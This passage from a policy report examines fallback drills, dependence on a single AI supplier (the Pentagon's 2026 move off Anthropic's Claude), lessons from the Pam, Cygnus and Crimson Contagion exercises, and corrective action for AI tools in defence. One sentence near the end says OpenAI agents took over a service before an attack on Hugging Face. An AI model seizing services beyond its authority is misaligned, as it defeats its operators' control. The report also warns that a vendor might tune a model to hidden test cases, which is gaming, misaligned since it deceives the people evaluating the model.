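Fallback procedures depend on skills that people lose when a machine does the work. The best recent measurement comes from a study of colonoscopies at four Polish centres where doctors had started to use AI that highlights growths (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025). Before the AI was introduced, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall. Armed forces have acted on the same worry with less evidence. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed lessons in navigating by the stars, partly because an enemy might interfere with GPS.

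A drill for the air-defence crews would take one night. A second team maintains the real radar picture with the tool running, so that the airspace stays protected. The controllers then switch the tool off for the drilling crew without warning and time the change to manual tracking, which takes 12 minutes. Controllers add simulated aircraft in steps, and the crew keeps 97 per cent of its tracks correct with 15 aircraft and 84 per cent with 20. The standard is 95 per cent, so manual tracking meets it for about 15 aircraft. If the morning peak brings 30, the plan needs a second crew or an order to delay flights.

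The result of a fallback drill depends on which crew takes part. If an air force sends its most experienced operators, it will measure the fallback at its best. It should pick a shift at random, and repeat the drill after a year in which the crew has mostly relied on the tool.

### One supplier, many users

A headquarters that has practised its fallback can still be left without a working tool if its backup depends on the same model, cloud or contractor as its main tool. Suppose two agencies plan to cover for each other, and each agency's AI tool is unavailable 1 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, both tools are down 0.01 per cent of the time, or about an hour a year. If half of each tool's downtime comes from a shared cloud service, both are down about 0.5 per cent of the time, or 44 hours a year. In both cases, each agency would see the same 1 per cent downtime in its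 own records.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 shows what losing a shared supplier involves. Anthropic's Claude was the first advanced AI model that US agencies used for classified work. The company wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported that on 27 February Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave it six months to hand its services over to another provider. The declaration came a day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

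*Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that on 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month to start moving off the products in use in the Iran operations. The decision about Anthropic also changed the Marine Corps' plans. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that on 20 March a Marine Corps colonel confirmed that his service would not use Claude in Maven.

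The six months ended in late August, before the transition was complete. On 10 September, Under Secretary Emil Michael said it was about 90 per cent done (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". The Department announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, 220 days after the order and 39 days after the deadline.

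Officials and outside sources disagree about when Maven stopped using Claude. Michael said that Maven had switched months earlier. According to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, people familiar with the matter told the BBC that staff were still using Claude in the last week before the announcement, including in operations against Iran. Several described Claude as embedded in Maven. Both accounts could be partly right if Maven gained new models before every user had stopped using Claude.

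A source close to Palantir, the company that operates Maven, told Scientific American that changing the model is simple. The magazine found that rewiring everything built around it is harder. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at CSET, said the delay showed that such models are not "plug and play". The Department now has several models, which protects it if one company leaves or falls behind, but not if Maven fails, because many analysts reach all of the models through Maven. Some allies also use Maven to share intelligence.

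The courts have not settled whether the exclusion will last. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a California judge struck down one version of the designation in August, and that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld another in September by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the appeals court accepted that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company cannot access the model after delivery. The full court had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case, according to Morse (2026) in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*.

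The episode is disappointing as a measurement. The 220 days cover an orderly handover in which the old model kept running, so a real cut-off would have been harsher. Michael did not say whether his 90 per cent referred to users, systems or tasks. He said that people working on Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster, but no public figures show how much intelligence work was late, wrong or never done.

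### Measuring the loss of a supplier

A planned test could supply those figures. Take a headquarters that normally produces 1,000 usable summaries a day with one model, where "usable" means correct and on time. The testers block access to the model and count what comes out each day. The work lost is

$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (q_0 - q_t)$$

where *q*₀ is normal daily output, *q*ₜ is usable output on day *t*, and *T* is the time to replacement, the number of days until output is back at the standard. The results below are invented.

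| Days | How staff work | Usable summaries a day | Summaries lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By hand, without practice | 200 | 800 |
| 2–5 | By hand | 400 | 2,400 |
| 6–10 | New model, with prompts and searches still under repair | 700 | 1,500 |
| 11 onwards | New model meets the standard | 1,000 | 0 |

Replacing the model takes ten days, and the headquarters loses 4,700 summaries. If the staff had practised and could write 600 a day by hand from the start, it would lose 3,500, although replacement would take just as long. Spending on drills reduces the work lost, while spending on a second model that engineers have already connected and tested shortens the replacement.

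A headquarters would not switch off its model for ten days during a war, but it could run the test in two parts. One shift could work without the model for a day while another covers the real task, and engineers could time how long it takes to replace the model on a copy of the system. The copy has to include the prompts, databases and display software, because the Pentagon's delay seems to have come from these. Combining the two results gives only an estimate, which is probably optimistic because staff in a one-day drill know that it will end.

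Agencies that share a supplier also have to run the test together. Suppose three agencies rely on the same contractor's engineers to connect a new model, and each job takes ten days. If each agency is tested separately, it will be working again on day 11. If all three lose the model at once and the engineers connect one agency at a time, the last will wait until day 31. The agencies should therefore agree beforehand which of them can wait longest.

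## Whether findings lead to changes

After the invented air-defence exercise, the systems branch had until 1 March to add build numbers to the commander's display to show which radar sites had the faulty AI tool. The test of the change is whether the next commander switches those sites to manual tracking in time.

Until a finding leads to a change, NATO would call it a lesson identified, not a lesson learned. Holdeman, a former emergency management director in Washington State, writes that "lessons learned" almost always end up as "lessons observed" because nobody acts on them.

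### What a corrective action needs

A corrective action needs an owner, a deadline, money and a retest. The owner should be one person with the authority to make the change, since a committee can stop meeting. Without money, the action competes with the existing work of the owner's staff. The retest has to measure the original problem, which in this case was how long it took to switch, not the absence of build numbers.

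| Status in the register | What has happened | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The air force agrees with the finding | Nobody has started work |
| Planned | The systems branch has a design and a budget | Other work may take the engineers |
| Installed | Build numbers appear on the display | They may be out of date, or commanders may not look at them |
| Retested | A new crew switches all four sites within ten minutes | The next update may break the display |

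Many organisations would close the action once the numbers appeared, and the validation rule in H.R. 8800 would let the Department of Defense do the same.

Retesting software can take more effort than repairing it, because ruling out a rare error like the Karsa mix-up can take hundreds of error-free runs.

### Hurricane Pam

The usual argument for exercises is that they prepare governments for real crises. In three well-documented cases, an exercise was followed by a crisis that closely resembled it.

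In spring 2001 the director of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) visited New Orleans and was surprised to find no federal plan for a catastrophic hurricane there, according to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate's later report. Officials rehearsed for such a hurricane in July 2004, using an imaginary storm called Pam. Beriwal (2005) describes the workshops, which her company ran, in *EIIP Virtual Forum Presentation*. Participants wrote the plan during the exercise and concentrated on what to do after landfall.

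The organisers of the storm response drill had wanted to include an evacuation. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reports Senator Susan Collins as saying that FEMA cut the funding, so the organisers left out the evacuation and simulated a less severe storm. They also postponed a follow-up session until July 2005, and Hurricane Katrina struck at the end of August.

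The plans were still drafts when Katrina struck. The Senate's report, *Hurricane Katrina*, found that officials ignored many of the exercise's warnings or applied them inadequately, though some used ideas from the drafts with some success. State and local officials argued that those ideas had reduced the damage. A House Select Committee concluded that the exercise showed all levels of government had recognised the danger.

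The failure to rehearse an evacuation turned out to matter. Louisiana moved drivers out efficiently by opening both sides of the motorways to outbound traffic, but about 100,000 New Orleans residents had no transport of their own, and more than 70,000 people were still in the city after the storm. A rehearsal might have exposed the shortage of buses, though it might not have changed the mayor's decision to wait until 19 hours before landfall to order everyone out.

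### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, more than 950 people from across the British government, the health service, prisons and local services spent three days rehearsing the seventh week of an influenza pandemic, in an exercise called Cygnus. Its main finding, quoted in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), was that Britain's plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". The exercise also produced 22 detailed lessons, including about the lack of spare capacity in hospitals and social care.

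On paper, the follow-up had most of what a corrective action needs. In March 2017 a committee of ministers set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, with a work plan and a deadline of early 2018. But in August 2017 a senior official warned that the Department of Health had not committed enough resources, and in April 2018 ministers postponed the deadline by a year. The ministers' committee did not meet after February 2017, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, when officials were busy planning for a no-deal Brexit.

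By June 2020, officials had completed eight of the 22 lessons in 44 months. At that pace, they would have completed the remaining 14 in late 2026. Matt Hancock, health secretary from 2018, told the inquiry that the board had reassured him because it was "a resourced structure to make it happen", but the number of completed actions would have reassured him less.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry blames shifting priorities, bureaucracy, lost institutional memory and a lack of openness for officials' failure to implement the lessons of past exercises. It concludes that the country would have been far better prepared if they had done so. That seems right about social care, but implementing all 22 lessons from Cygnus would not have given Britain a mass testing system. The exercise began in the seventh week of a simulated influenza outbreak, so players never tried to stop the virus at the start, and no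 British exercise had tested mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

The delay also had some benefits. The former minister Oliver Dowden said preparing for a no-deal exit had brought in about 15,000 extra staff, whom the government could redeploy in the pandemic. The board had also finished a draft pandemic bill.

### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran the Crimson Contagion exercise in stages between January and August 2019 (City of Chicago, 2019). In the scenario, a new influenza virus spread from China around the world. The players expected 110 million Americans to fall ill, according to a *New York Times* report relayed by HuffPost.

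HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that players were unsure which federal agency led which part of the response, and that states did not know which channels to use to ask for information. The report is dated January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first case of Covid-19. Its first three headings are statutory authorities, funding and planning. An office could hardly have corrected the problems with statutory authorities and funding by itself in the five months between the main exercise and the pandemic.

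HHS and FEMA officials later told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that they had not been able to act on the findings before the pandemic response took over. But the problems were not new. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) counted 74 exercises on biological threats between 2009 and 2019 that involved more than one federal department. The auditors read 19 after-action reports, from 11 exercises and eight responses to real outbreaks, and found 155 areas for improvement that concerned several agencies. Of these, 106 were about coordinating the response or managing information, problems that came up throughout the decade.

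GAO did not check what had happened to each corrective action, so its count does not show which problems were never fixed and which came back after being fixed. Officials said preparedness had steadily improved since 2009 and pointed to revised plans. However, the agencies did not routinely compare results to look for common causes. For 32 of the 74 exercises, GAO could not obtain an after-action report or similar detail. Agencies had never written some of these reports and could not find others.

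### Other explanations for the failures

These three cases are famous because the crisis went badly. If an exercise had led to a fix and the next emergency was handled well, no inquiry would have investigated it. The three cases therefore cannot show how often exercises fail to produce change.

The number of exercises also makes the resemblance between exercise and crisis less remarkable. Of the 71 American exercises whose scenario GAO could identify, 22 were about natural influenza. With that many, one was likely to come shortly before a real pandemic and later look like a prediction.

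The three governments also did not have the same chance to act. Thirteen months passed between Pam and Katrina, and more than three years between Cygnus and Covid-19. Cygnus is the strongest evidence of neglect, because the work was already under way and past its deadline. Pam is better evidence about the role of money and attention. In 2004, only two of more than 200 US homeland security exercises were hurricane drills, according to PBS (2006).

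Some findings are too large for a corrective action. No official can fix "insufficient capability" across a health service in the way an engineer can add build numbers to a display by March. Exercise organisers could separate faults that a named person can repair from decisions that need a minister and a budget. Otherwise the small repairs get done, and the percentage of completed actions hides the large problems that remain.

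### Do exercises improve performance?

Most research on emergency exercises comes from health care, and the studies are weakly designed. Hsu and colleagues (2004) reviewed 21 studies of training for hospital staff in mass-casualty incidents. Drills helped staff learn procedures and revealed problems, but few of the evaluations were rigorous. Williams and colleagues (2008) reviewed disaster training for health workers and judged the evidence insufficient to say whether it improved their knowledge and skills. In a broader review of health emergency exercises, Skryabina and colleagues (2017) found benefits mainly in participants' knowledge and confidence, which were often self-reported in questionnaires.

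Participants' confidence after an exercise is a poor measure of their performance. A commander who comes away feeling ready may be slower to doubt her AI tool than one who comes away worried. Studies that question people before and after an exercise but have no comparison group also cannot separate the effect of the exercise from the effect of being asked the same questions twice.

The evidence is better for debriefs, in which a team reviews what it has just done. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25 per cent on average, compared with control groups. This supports holding a hotwash, the debrief at the end of an exercise. But the finding concerns participants, who can change their own habits, and doesn't show that a ministry will rewrite a contract because of what they said.

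### Do reports and investigations reduce accidents?

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which cannot order changes, says that recipients have acted on more than 80 per cent of its recommendations. The Department of Transportation must by law respond within 90 days to each recommendation addressed to it, and the board publishes whether it finds the response acceptable.

That rate is impressive, but it does not measure how many accidents were prevented. Investigators may avoid making recommendations that they expect a regulator to reject, and easy changes count as much as hard ones. The rate also does not show how long changes take. After a head-on train collision in Connecticut in 1969, the board began calling for technology that stops a train automatically before a collision. Congress required it on many lines in 2008, and railways finished installing it in 2020. The board has linked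 more than 300 deaths during that time to accidents that the technology could have prevented.

Incident reports often lead to little change. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department traced 293 cases in which hospital care had harmed patients. Staff reported 40 of them, hospitals investigated 28, and five led to a change in policy or practice. More reports would do little good if hospitals still changed something after only one in eight.

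Studies of whether incident reporting is linked to safety have had mixed results. Jones and colleagues (1999) found that injuries fell at the Norwegian company Norsk Hydro as staff reported more near misses. But managers who encourage reporting probably also buy better equipment and enforce rules, so reporting may not have caused the fall. Howell and colleagues (2015) found no significant link between the number of incidents that English hospitals reported and their death rates. A hospital may report many incidents because it is dangerous or because its staff report conscientiously, so this result does not prove that reporting is useless.

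Aviation has the same difficulty. The 1974 crash near Dulles led to the reporting system that NASA now runs, but it also led regulators to require devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. Crashes of that kind became rarer, and nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from reports. The best argument for near-miss reporting is that it can reveal a fault in time for someone to correct it, but this benefit depends on whether someone acts on the report.

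### Why AI in defence is harder to correct

**A vendor may replace a model before a fix is installed.** Suppose a vendor replaces its model every 180 days, and a correction takes 120 days from report to installation. If reports arrive evenly, only the third that arrive in the first 60 days can lead to a correction while that model is still in use. The new model may also confuse the two Karsas, particularly if it uses the same prompt and database query, but a manager will be tempted to close the remaining reports because the faulty model has been retired.

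A better response is to turn each finding into a test that every later build must pass. For the Karsa error, the headquarters could keep 50 pairs of places with the same name and test each update on them before accepting it. It could keep using the pairs after the model is replaced. The vendor shouldn't see all the pairs, or it could tune the model to those cases without fixing the general fault.

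**Some repairs require the vendor.** A headquarters can add a sector filter or tell analysts to check place names, but it cannot retrain the model. The vendor may have thousands of other customers, and a change that helps the army may make the product worse for them. The vendor may also never see the classified input that caused the failure. A contract can set the vendor a deadline and let the army keep the old build until the new one passes testing. Until then, the register should list the filter as a workaround and leave the action open.

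**Secrecy keeps lessons from people who need them.** The lessons of Cygnus failed to reach some of these people even though no military secret was involved. Only eight of 42 local emergency partnerships took part. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the report in 2020 only after another organisation had gone to court. A defence ministry would have stronger reasons to withhold its findings, and would probably share them less widely.

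**Pressure to deploy takes away the people who would act on findings.** In Britain, planning for a no-deal Brexit took staff from pandemic preparation. In a defence ministry, the engineers who understand last year's tool are likely to be installing this year's. Speed also encourages narrow repairs. Less than a week before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders repaired the service that its agents had taken over, but their leaders missed the significance of the message board.

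### Remedies

A sanitised bulletin contains only the part of a report below the tear line, which leaves out the operation in which the fault appeared. The closest working example is the US cyber agency CISA's public catalogue, started in 2021, of software flaws that attackers are known to have used. It lists the product and the flaw but not the victims, and civilian federal agencies must fix each flaw by a set date. Bitsight, a company that sells security ratings, reported in 2024 that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix flaws in the catalogue and 621 days to fix others. The catalogue cannot explain the whole gap, because flaws that attackers already use would get attention anyway. Still, short notices with deadlines seem to work better than long reports, and a defence ministry could circulate them on a restricted network.

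Public tracking makes it harder for an action to be dropped unnoticed. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of each civil emergency exercise, and within six months a plan that sets out who will do what. The UK Government (2025) has since published updates on each recommendation, and in March 2026 it promised to track its later commitments on a public dashboard. It is too early to say whether this speeds up the work. The transport board's high acceptance rate is encouraging, but the board also benefits from a legal duty to reply to its recommendations, respected investigators and a public that cares about crashes.

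The recommendation to publish has an exception for national security, which would cover most military exercises on AI. A ministry could still publish how many actions are open, how old they are and how many have passed a retest, and a parliamentary committee with security clearances could read the details. The age of open actions is the most useful of these figures, because officials can improve a completion rate by adding easy tasks.

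The inquiry also recommends a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. Britain held its next one, Pegasus, in autumn 2025, nine years after Cygnus. Holding exercises often is not enough, as the 74 American ones show. An exercise can serve as a retest only if its organisers start from the old list of actions and include events that would expose the same faults.

Another problem is that players remember a scenario if it is repeated exactly. If the same air-defence commander switches the sites in nine minutes the second time, she may just have remembered the wind farms. The organisers should keep the underlying fault, change the places and the clues, and bring in new crews. A single crew could also be fast by luck. If half of all crews would have met the ten-minute standard without the new display, all five crews in a test would do so by chance only about 3 per cent of the time.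 Five short sessions take more work than adding a line to a register, so an air force would have to reserve them for faults that could kill people.
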